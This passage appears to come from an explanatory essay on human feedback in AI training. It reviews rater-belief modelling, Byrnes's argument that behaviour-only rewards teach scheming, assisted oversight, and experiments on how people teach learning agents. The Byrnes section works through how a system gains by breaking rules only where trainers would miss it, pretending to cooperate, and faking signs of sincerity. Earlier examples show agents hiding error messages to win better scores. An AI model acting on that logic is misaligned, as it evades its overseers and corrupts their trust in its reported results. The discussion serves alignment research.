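Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment would give scores that were right on average. If the agent always discards errors, this rater scores a clean log at 3.6, the policy's true value. This rater has the third level of understanding, knowing what the model has learned, but that may not be enough for an algorithm that compares individual attempts. When the same rater scores an attempt that leaves errors visible, the average is 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × (−5), or about 0.2, so training still favours discarding them. Showing the rater the command would be much simpler.

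### Correcting for what the rater believed

A reward designer who can't show raters everything may still be able to correct for what they didn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed, assuming they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, several sets of values fitted the ratings equally well, and the method produced a wrong one.

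Raters don't really hold beliefs about every step an agent took, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features that a person might notice. In their example, raters sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only hovering in front of it. A designer who knew about this mistake could attribute the raters' approval to the grasp they thought they saw instead of to the hovering.

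In this model, a rating is the sum of the features that the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. If a rater gives 4 points to working code and overlooks a security flaw in it, the rating contains no information about how the rater values flaws, and a reward function that rewards flaws would fit it. If the rater then gives −6 to otherwise identical code after spotting a flaw, the designer can infer that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the first score from 4 to −6. Raters don't have to catch every flaw for this to work, but they must sometimes notice each kind of flaw, and the designer must know when they did.

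Lang and Forré suggest that a designer could use a large model's internal representations to work out what thousands of raters noticed. One copy of the model would process the full record. Another would process only what the rater saw, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator, and a probe would learn to predict the ratings from that copy's activity. The designer would then apply the probe to the first copy. Nobody would have to interpret the representations, but the method works only if the second copy shares the rater's blind spots internally as well as in what it writes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they ran no experiments on it.

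### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

*Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that better judging of behaviour will never be enough. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. Scores from human raters, checking programs and reward models that read text all fit this definition. Under such a reward, a system loses reward for stealing only when someone detects the theft. A system that learns "don't get caught stealing" therefore earns as much as one that learns "don't steal" where detection works, and more where it fails.

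Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to break a rule. It gains 3 points for each breach its trainers miss and loses 10 for each one they catch, and they would catch 95. Never breaking the rule earns 0, and always breaking it earns −935. Breaking it only on the five occasions the trainers would miss earns 15. If the trainers improve their checks to catch 99, breaking the rule only on the one occasion they would miss earns 3, which is still more than the system earns by never breaking it.

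Byrnes expects this to generalise into scheming, where a system pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to do something drastic, such as copying itself out of the laboratory. He thinks laying traps for the system would not remove the motive, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot opens the gates. He also doubts that systems will prefer honesty just because it is the simpler rule, since game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

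The alternative is to make rewards depend partly on the system's thoughts. Byrnes believes that human social instincts work like this, with the brain applying a rudimentary kind of interpretability to itself. But he doesn't claim that every such reward helps. Curiosity, for instance, is a reward that depends on internal states, and he thinks it makes the problem harder. One commenter objected that a system could also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agreed. (Developers have since tried rewards on internal states in practice.)

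He writes mainly about a future kind of AI that learns and plans as the brain does. He applies the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement training, which he did not think was true of the models he was writing about.

### Judging consequences, and judging with help

For many tasks, judges don't need to look inside the model. A program that checks whether an answer is 77 works equally well whatever produced the answer. Someone who doubts a clean log can try to run the software. Where an agent might tamper with the evidence, designers can add independent checks, such as several cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues accept that this might work for the diamond, but they want a method that doesn't depend on people outguessing the system.

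Waiting to see the consequences is less attractive when they could be severe. Suppose a model proposes a plan for a particle accelerator, and the judge cannot understand the plan. The judge can approve it and see what happens, or reject it and lose any benefit it might have brought.

Other AI systems could help the judge understand the plan. An AI critic might read thousands of lines of commands and point to the one that discards error messages, so the judge only has to check that line. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and rebut each other's arguments. If they disagree about a calculation with 1,024 steps, the judge can ask which half contains the mistake and repeat the question for that half, until after ten rounds one step is left to check. A person can also split a task into parts and have assistants split those further, until each part is small enough to judge directly.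 With all of these methods, the judge learns more about the case at hand but nothing about the network.

This help takes a lot of resources, but it can still be practical. If judging an attempt takes ten times the resources of making one, developers can keep the total resources for each task roughly equal by judging one attempt in ten.

Replying to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the assistants do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the system in training cannot systematically exploit them. Developers could start from a trustworthy person and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Imperfect oversight can be enough to discourage rule-breaking. Suppose a random audit gives each of the five breaches that the trainers would have missed a 50% chance of being caught. Each breach then earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10), or −3.5 points on average, so breaking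 the rule loses points at every opportunity, although some breaches still go unnoticed. Rule-breaking gained points before because the system could predict which breaches the trainers would miss. Reading internal states does not automatically solve that problem, because a probe may also miss breaches in predictable ways.

Byrnes conceded that AI assistants might keep a system from sliding very far towards scheming. But he maintains that it would still *want* to break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it, much as a child who loves climbing might want to climb Everest. He argues that every undetected breach teaches the system that breaking rules without being caught is good. But if breaches go undetected only rarely and unpredictably, the average lesson is that breaking the rule isn't worthwhile, and it isn't clear which lesson a real system would generalise.

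Christiano and colleagues give a different reason to doubt assisted judging, which applies even if debate and task-splitting work as intended. Training may give a network knowledge that would take far more computation to explain than it took to acquire. They compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which could take much more computation to train. If a plan depended on such knowledge, no debate using a practical amount of computation would show the judge the relevant fact. They claim only that this is plausible, which is enough for them because they want a method that works in the worst case. Their argument is a good reason not to treat assisted judging as a guarantee, but weak evidence that it will fail on any particular system.

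### Knowing what the model knows

Knowing what information a model has is different from knowing how its network works. In the installation example, to score the agent correctly, a rater needs to know that the installation failed. The rater can find this out by trying to run the program, without learning anything about the network. A researcher could identify every feature that leads the agent to discard error messages and still not know whether this installation failed.

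Looking inside the model for such facts is worthwhile only if the judge has no easier way to get them. The diamond example is constructed so that no easier way exists. In the clean log example, the judge could read the agent's commands, which are ordinary text that the designer chose not to show. For most rating tasks, then, it makes sense to ask what else the judge could see before asking what the network represents.

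Byrnes's argument instead assumes that the system comes across gaps in the checks during training, can recognise them, and generalises from them to much more serious opportunities. If this is right, giving the judge more facts about each case will help only to the extent that it closes those gaps. Even perfectly accurate scores would not reveal the system's motive, because different motives can produce the same scores.

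Christiano distinguishes two reasons for looking inside a model, which correspond roughly to these two problems. The first is to find out what the model knows, so that a judge can evaluate what it did. The second is to find the conditions under which it would behave differently, so that developers can train it on them. Raters need only the first kind of information, and they can often get it without looking inside the model. A team that has to vouch for a finished model also needs the second.

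## Experiments with people: what trainers assume about the learner

Even someone who knows exactly how good a behaviour was has to choose a score for it, and that choice depends on what they expect the learner to do with the score. Researchers have studied these expectations by asking ordinary people to train simple learners with rewards and punishments. The participants score behaviour as raters of language models do, but they also watch the learner change in response, which those raters rarely do.

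### Rewards as guidance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a game called Sophie's Kitchen. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. At any moment the player could send the robot a number between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the number was about. The algorithm ignored these clicks and treated every number as an ordinary reward.

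Many players used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. When the robot faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray sitting there, apparently meaning that the robot should pick it up. These rewards made no sense as feedback, because an empty bowl or tray on the shelf is no achievement, but the algorithm treated them as feedback and reinforced whatever the robot had just done.

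Players also praised more than they punished. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest another explanation. The robot didn't visibly react to punishment, so people may have felt ignored and stopped punishing it.

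All but one of the players still managed to teach the task. Many learned that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it. Players also gave rewards more often as training went on, although Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. The researchers attribute the increase to players seeing that their feedback was working.

### Reinforcement or communication?

Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. The owner may intend the biscuits as reinforcement, expecting the dog to do whatever brings more of them, or as communication, expecting the dog to understand that the step was correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people intend their feedback as reinforcement or as communication. The test relied on the fact that feedback can work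 well as communication but fail badly as reinforcement.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step back. A step back followed by a step forward earns +0.5, a *positive reward cycle* that the dog can repeat forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping forever from the tile next to the house is worth about 2.1 points, while going in is worth 1. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to loop. If the house is four steps away and the dog has ten steps, walking straight there earns 4 points, but looping three times on the way earns 5.5.

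The owner could fix this by taking away at least 1 point for each step back, or by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house. (Reward shaping avoids such loops by design.)

Ho and colleagues described two kinds of learner mathematically. A reward-maximising learner chooses the action with the highest value of

Q = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback it expects for its best later actions, and γ is the discount factor. An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind:

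P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × P(f₂ | policy) × …

where f₁ and f₂ are now the pieces of feedback it has already received. Suppose three moves are possible from a tile, and the learner thinks each is equally likely to be the one the teacher wants. It also assumes that teachers praise the right move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. One piece of praise for moving right raises the probability that this is the correct move from 33% to 82%, and a second raises it to 98%. More praise makes the learner surer, but gives it no reason to go back and collect the praise again.

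In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online rated 24 single moves, each by a different cartoon dog, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would exploit. Some loops included punishments, and the researchers counted these only if the person's own answers about what dogs prefer implied that a dog would find the loop worthwhile.

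### Six learners, ten days

People might notice the problem once a dog started to exploit it, so Ho and colleagues ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which every participant trained one of six learning algorithms. Two were action-signalling learners with different initial beliefs about what a teacher might want. The other four maximised reward, two by trial and error and two by planning ahead with a map of the grid. In each of these pairs, one algorithm began with optimistic expectations about untried actions and the other with neutral ones.

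Each participant had ten "game days" of up to ten steps each to teach the learner to reach a goal four steps away without leaving the path. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended on how well the learner did alone afterward. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the studies and as a four-year-old boy called Alex in the third.

People taught all six learners to stay on the path. They also taught the action-signalling learners to finish the task, but largely failed with the reward-maximising ones, which kept moving around and collecting rewards without reaching the goal. The task was teachable, since in simulations a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the goal and punished steps backwards or off the path succeeded with every learner.

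Participants did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps any more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it was not. In the first of the three studies, learners that planned ahead got slightly larger rewards than those that learned by trial and error, although planning made them better at exploiting loops. The learners best at maximising reward were generally the hardest to teach, and some of the weaker ones completed the task only because they had not found the loop that earned the most reward. A trainer's mistaken assumption can therefore go unnoticed with a weak learner but cause problems with a more capable one.

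The participants were probably paying attention. In a separate experiment, the researchers programmed a dog to improve over several days regardless of feedback, and people's estimates of its ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its true ability. The participants had a fairly good idea of what the dog had learned (level three of the four levels of understanding) but a wrong idea of how it used feedback (level two). A trainer who watches a dog walk back and forth can see that something is wrong but can't tell from this that the praise is causing it.

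The participants spent only a short time with each learner, and they were thinking about dogs and children, who may well understand praise as communication. Ho and colleagues did not test learners described as artificial intelligence. But expertise does not reliably prevent positive reward cycles, which they note are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

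The action-signalling learner assumes that a correct move gets the same kind of feedback whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't give feedback this way. They told participants that a virtual dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing forbidden cells. Participants watched the dog perform at that level twice. On the third attempt, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the forbidden cells. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

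| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Alright: the detour | −18.3 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner would normally do. Suppose crossing the forbidden cells is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5 for a dog that nearly always crosses the cells, but 5 − 10 = −5 for a dog that has mastered the shortest route.

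The experiment supports the general idea better than this formula. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet people punished that dog, perhaps for not improving. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, so the clear finding is that people praise a mediocre action from a bad learner and punish it from a better one.

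The researchers built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. Algorithms that scale each update by the advantage normally have to estimate it from rewards, but COACH uses the trainer's feedback as the advantage. In its basic form, each piece of feedback affects only the action it was given for, so a learner that gets +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back becomes more likely to step forward and less likely to step back. It does not add the two together and learn to step back and forth for a net gain of +0.5.

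To give exactly the right feedback, a trainer would have to observe the learner's policy directly. In practice, trainers estimate it from the learner's actions. These estimates were good enough to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer couldn't see the image features it was using.

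An older algorithm, TAMER, learned only the three simpler behaviours. TAMER predicts what feedback a person would give for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. In one test, the researchers gave the robot many rewards in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing the same thing. TAMER treated the smaller total as a lower rating, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour. The trainer in these tests was a co-author of the paper who understood the algorithm, so the tests don't show how well a newcomer would manage.

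### Does it matter that people know they are teaching?

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) expected people to give different feedback if they knew a learner was using it. The researchers had students train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One group knew the agent was learning from them, while the other believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

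In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made some agents choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent. This seemed to draw more feedback from participants who trained their agents well, though the evidence was weak. The extra feedback did not improve learning, and across all participants, agents that always chose the move they rated highest learned to play better than agents made to choose worse moves.

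Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* that people change their behaviour when they think they are training an AI. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other decides whether to accept. The researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to WashU, their university. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share even when it cost them money, and they continued to do so after learning that the training had ended.

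The difference is likely because players mostly agree on what makes a good Tetris move, whereas accepting an unfair offer expresses a view about how people should behave. TAMER may also have been robust to any differences in the Tetris feedback. Participants' motives in the ultimatum game are also unclear. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers did not ask about them, and that the game may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

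### What people think is going on inside

In most of these experiments, researchers had to infer people's assumptions from their feedback. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people about their assumptions directly. They interviewed nine people, then showed 34 others videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table.

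Observers were good at judging progress. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the other robot faster later, which matched the robots' actual rewards. Their explanations were less accurate. They described robots that had goals, remembered mistakes and weighed their options. In the interviews, one goal people inferred was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in the reward represented safety. Of 1,105 statements in the larger study, only eight explicitly mentioned machine learning mechanisms.

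The questions may have encouraged such answers, since the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the questionnaire included questions about the robot's goals and knowledge. Still, the result fits Ho and colleagues' finding that people can track what a learner does while misunderstanding how it learns.

The same 34 people also said how they would help each robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) organised the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS, which stands for the *trigger* that makes someone step in, the *objective* they want to achieve, the *signal* they send and their overall *strategy*. For example, someone sees the robot arm swing too far (trigger), wants it to move more precisely (objective), tells it to make shorter movements (signal) and plans to keep correcting it as it learns (strategy).

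Besides giving rewards and punishments, people wanted to demonstrate the task, suggest corrections, provide information such as a map of the room, or leave the robot alone. Offering a map assumes that the robot has an internal model of the world to add it to, which the simple learner in the cleaning task lacked. Some participants wanted to act as engineers or designers instead of coaches, by adding a sensor or removing some of the vases. Nobody taught a robot in this study, so it shows what people would like to do but not whether it would work.

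### Teaching the trainer or changing the learner

One remedy is to teach people what the algorithm assumes about their feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests this for feedback given as comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In the game used, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal.

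Suppose the goal is five moves away. In clip A, the vehicle makes two moves away from it and collects two coins, for a total of 0. In clip B, it makes two moves towards the goal, for a total of −2. Algorithms usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total, called the *partial return*, which here is A. But the vehicle in clip A is now seven moves from the goal and can finish with at most 0 + 50 − 7 = 43 points, while the one in clip B can finish with −2 + 50 − 3 = 45. A person who judges *regret*, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones, will prefer B. The gap is 2 points either way, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance of choosing A if people judge partial return, and an 88% chance of choosing B if they judge regret. An algorithm built on the wrong assumption will learn the wrong rewards even when people choose sensibly.

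Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got people's choices to match either assumption closely by showing them the relevant totals, or by training them to judge clips in that way. Showing the totals isn't a practical solution, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training is more practical, but in a follow-up experiment people trained on one task did not conform to one of the assumptions on a new task, possibly because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question was the easiest change and helped only in some cases. (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested feedback to the teachers themselves, which belongs with the experiments that display the learner's state.)

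The other remedy is to build a learner that fits how people already teach, as COACH and the action-signalling learners do. The rater then needs to know little about the algorithm, but the designer has to understand the raters, which is hard because people teach differently. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner designed only for the first group will misinterpret the second group's rewards.

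For most purposes, I expect fixing the algorithm to help more than training the raters, because designers can fix an algorithm once but would have to train every new rater.

 

### From grid worlds to paid raters

Positive reward cycles are not a danger when a rater compares two complete answers, because each answer counts as a single action that ends the episode, and the model can't go back and repeat anything. Ho and colleagues point out that reinforcement and communication call for the same feedback when the learner makes only one choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between their assumptions largely disappear for single-step decisions. This may help explain why the raters who taught Christiano and colleagues' robot a backflip did not need to understand the algorithm, although they judged clips of many actions rather than single choices.

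The same danger arises when a model earns rewards at several points during a long task. A coding agent that gained 1 point for each test it fixed and lost 0.5 for each test it broke could keep breaking and repairing the same test. Here the reward designer would usually be at fault, and could find the loop by adding up the rewards, without examining the network.

Comparisons also reduce the effect that MacGlashan and colleagues found. If a rater judges every answer relative to what they expect from the model, those expectations affect both answers equally and don't change which one they choose. When answers are scored separately, the scores can shift with the rater's expectations. A mediocre answer might get 7 out of 10 early in training and 4 a month later, when the rater has come to expect more, and a reward model trained on both scores would have to treat the change as noise.

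The tendency to use feedback as a message seems the most likely to carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach norms to a system they believed they were training. A rater who thinks a model has become too wordy might choose a short answer with a small mistake over a long, correct one to teach it to be brief. The reward model is trained only on the choice, so it may learn to ignore small mistakes.

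*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that feedback on a particular action, on a mistaken goal and on a general preference should be treated as distinct. The paper does not test a solution, but a designer could ask raters which answer is better and, in a separate box, what the model should do differently in future. A rater could then choose the correct answer and still complain about its length.

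## Experiments with people: does seeing inside the learner help?

People often misjudge how a learner uses their feedback, so showing them what is happening inside the learner might help. Several research groups have tested this by comparing trainers who were given a display of the learner's state with trainers who were given a different display or none. The trainers acted as raters, and most were volunteers or paid online workers teaching small learners.

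### Showing what the learner expects to happen next

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis, added a gaze display to the cake-baking game Sophie's Kitchen. In this version, players could click on an object to suggest that the robot use it, and the algorithm followed the suggestion. Before each action, the robot turned to face the object involved in each of the actions with the highest estimated values, for a second each. When one action clearly had the highest value, the robot looked at one object and then acted. When several had similarly high values, it looked around for longer.

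Thomaz put the game online and compared players whose robot used this gaze with players whose robot only waited for a fixed time. Players who saw the gaze gave 48% of their suggestions when the robot had three or more good options, compared with 36% for the other players. They gave 79% when it had three or fewer, compared with 85%. (Moments with exactly three options count in both figures.) Players who saw the gaze therefore gave more of their help when the robot was undecided. But their robot also paused for longer at those moments, which gave them more time to click, so the gaze may not explain the whole difference.

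These figures describe the timing of the help, not how well the robot learned, and later papers disagree about the effect on learning. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) write in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that the gaze made guidance less redundant but did not further improve learning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) write in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that it sped up learning. MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends that agents reveal their intentions this way to get the best training from people, which goes further than the timing results can support.

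Thomaz also tested a physical robot called Leonardo. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For nine people, the robot looked at whatever they pointed to, nodded, and shrugged when it could not interpret an instruction. For another nine, it gave none of these cues. The average time was 105 seconds with the cues and 176 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without, because the cues let people see the robot looking at the wrong button and correct it immediately. People who did not get the cues asked the robot to point to a button almost five times as often.

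Someone who teaches by demonstration has even less evidence of what the learner has learned, because the learner doesn't act during the lesson. Huang and colleagues asked 87 online workers to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task twice, first without seeing the learner's predictions and then with them displayed. In the second lesson, the learner moved to the bin where it predicted the chosen object would go, and then the correct answer appeared. The researchers tested three kinds of learner.

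| Learner | Effect of the display on learning | Effect on the teacher's estimate of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference between rules | No difference | More accurate |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Unable to represent shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

The learner that preferred the nearest bin kept predicting the wrong bin for outer-ring objects, so people showed it more of those objects, and it learned the shape rule. People did the same, for longer, with the learner that couldn't represent shape, but it could never learn that rule. The extra examples probably also obscured the nearest-bin rule, which it could have learned. Everyone taught without the display first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, though practice would not easily explain why only one kind of learner improved.

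The third learner matters most to a team that has to vouch for a finished system. The display made training worse, but it also corrected people's mistaken belief that the learner had understood. Someone deciding whether to use the learner might well accept worse training to avoid that mistake.

Showing teachers more about the learner did not always help. In one version, the learner moved faster when it was more confident, but this did not significantly affect how well it learned. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with a real robot that looked towards its predicted bin, only nine of 17 students realised what the gaze meant. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. The robot learned better with the gaze only when its teacher was one of those nine.

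### When people teach to the display

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw the game with a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty. All the participants could train their agents as much as they liked over seven days.

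The uncertainty chart measured how far the current position was from positions where the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar ones. If these distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. When the trainer presses either feedback button, the current position joins the list, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. Praising a terrible move shortens the bar exactly as much as punishing it.

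Both charts led trainers to give more feedback than the group that saw only the game, by 165% with the performance chart and 390% with the uncertainty chart. The final agents cleared an average of 1,241.8 lines with the performance chart, 926.5 with no chart and 645.1 with the uncertainty chart. Neither chart group's agents differed significantly from those of the group without a chart (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so this ranking could easily be due to chance, although Li and colleagues conclude that only the performance chart improved training.

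Their explanation is the management saying "you get what you measure". People with the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a wider range of positions, including many with blocks piled up in the middle, where feedback probably taught the agent little. Within this group, people who gave more focused feedback ended up with better agents. The 2015 version of the paper adds a simulation in which trainers give poor feedback just to shrink the bar. The simulation shows that such a distraction could lower performance, but not that it did so in the experiment.

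The performance chart also showed only the agent's results, not its internals. Anyone who watched enough games could have compiled it.

### Previewing the effect of feedback

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, ran a much larger experiment. They recruited 791 online workers, excluded 42, and had each of the remaining 749 train three virtual dogs. Each dog was on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to the door, and the trainer had to teach it to head for the door from every tile.

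Rewarding the dog for going home doesn't work, because it then reappears on the same tile and never visits the others. The trainer first has to drive it away from the door, using as little reward and punishment as possible, and then reverse the lesson on every tile. The researchers used a deep learning method to find an optimal teaching strategy, which relies on exact knowledge of how the dog learns and takes 11 steps on average, while participants had up to 40 steps.

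All participants saw a "brain scanner" above the tiles, which showed the dog's current values for going left and right from each tile and the direction it would choose. They gave feedback with a slider that ran from −1 to 1. In one condition, the display changed as they moved the slider, so they could preview a score's effect before giving it. In the other, it changed only after they gave the score.

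The experiment therefore tests only the effect of the preview. It cannot show whether seeing the dog's values is better than seeing nothing, although Chuang and colleagues describe their result as evidence that seeing the agent's "guts" is not very important.

Four of the six kinds of dog used Q-learning, which updates the value of an action as follows:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (feedback + γ × best value on the next tile)

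The learning rate α sets how much new experience replaces old, and was 0.9 for all four dogs. The discount factor γ ranged from 0, which gives future reward no weight, to 0.9. The other two dogs were versions of Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner, one that added up the feedback for each move and one that averaged it.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
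|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signalling, adds feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

The preview had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.42). Among the dogs that learned, it reduced the average number of steps by between one and four for five of the six learners. Participants still took about 21 steps with the easiest learner, nearly twice as many as the optimal teacher.

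That comparison makes the participants look slightly worse than they were. The researchers discarded 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, the optimal teacher's average, reasoning that their trainers had probably been lucky. But the optimal teacher would also beat its average on some attempts. The participants were responding to the dog's progress. When the researchers shuffled each person's feedback for each move and used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs, none learned the task.

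The choice of learner mattered much more than the preview. People did best with the dog that ignored future reward, and its success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the dog with γ = 0.9. In theory, an optimal teacher can train any of the Q-learners equally quickly, as Chuang and colleagues proved, but their proof allows rewards of any size, while the slider limited them.

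The far-sighted dog is confusing because punishing a step can raise the value the dog gives it. Suppose stepping left has a value of 0, the best value on the next tile is 0.8, and the trainer punishes the step with −0.5. For the dog with γ = 0, the new value is 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45. For the dog with γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.72), or about 0.2.

The action-signalling dogs also ignore future reward, so that alone doesn't make a learner easy to teach. This task also requires the trainer to reverse an earlier lesson. If a move earns +1 and then −1, its value is −0.81 for the Q-learner with γ = 0, but exactly 0 for either action-signalling dog, because those dogs weight old and new feedback equally. Ho and colleagues' participants had taught action-signalling learners well, but on a task that required no unlearning.

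The task requires a plan that starts by teaching the dog to do the wrong thing, and a preview of the next update does not show people such a plan. The preview might have helped more if their main difficulty had been predicting the effect of a single score.

### Comparing what the learner learned with what the trainer wanted

Some displays do more of this work for the trainer. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* tested one with three groups of 50 people, who taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to Sudoku. They showed it three tokens at a time. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that colours can be unique. With each set, people wrote up to ten words about what they meant to teach. A language model matched these words to the possible concepts, and the system calculated

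mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all learned concepts)

or set the mismatch to 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose someone wants to teach unique colours and shows a blue circle, a red circle and a yellow triangle, all small. The robot learns that colours can be unique, but it also learns "small", so the mismatch is 0.5.

One group received feedback based on this score. A second group heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third got neither kind of feedback. Everyone saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth set. The groups' average results were 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 out of 13. The first group clearly did better than the third (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the second was only just significant in a one-sided test.

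The first group taught better but did not feel that they understood the robot any better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. They also had less idea than the second group of how the system calculated their feedback. They seem to have used the score to decide when to abandon an approach, without learning from it why the approach had failed.

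A trainer also has to decide whether to keep what the learner has learned. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid containing lava. After each of five rounds, the system chose the policy from a pre-trained collection that best matched their corrections. This selection stood in for training, and the new policy was sometimes worse than the old one, as can happen in training.

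Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. The first group saw the policies on the board where its members had just made corrections, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group had to accept every update and saw no demonstration.

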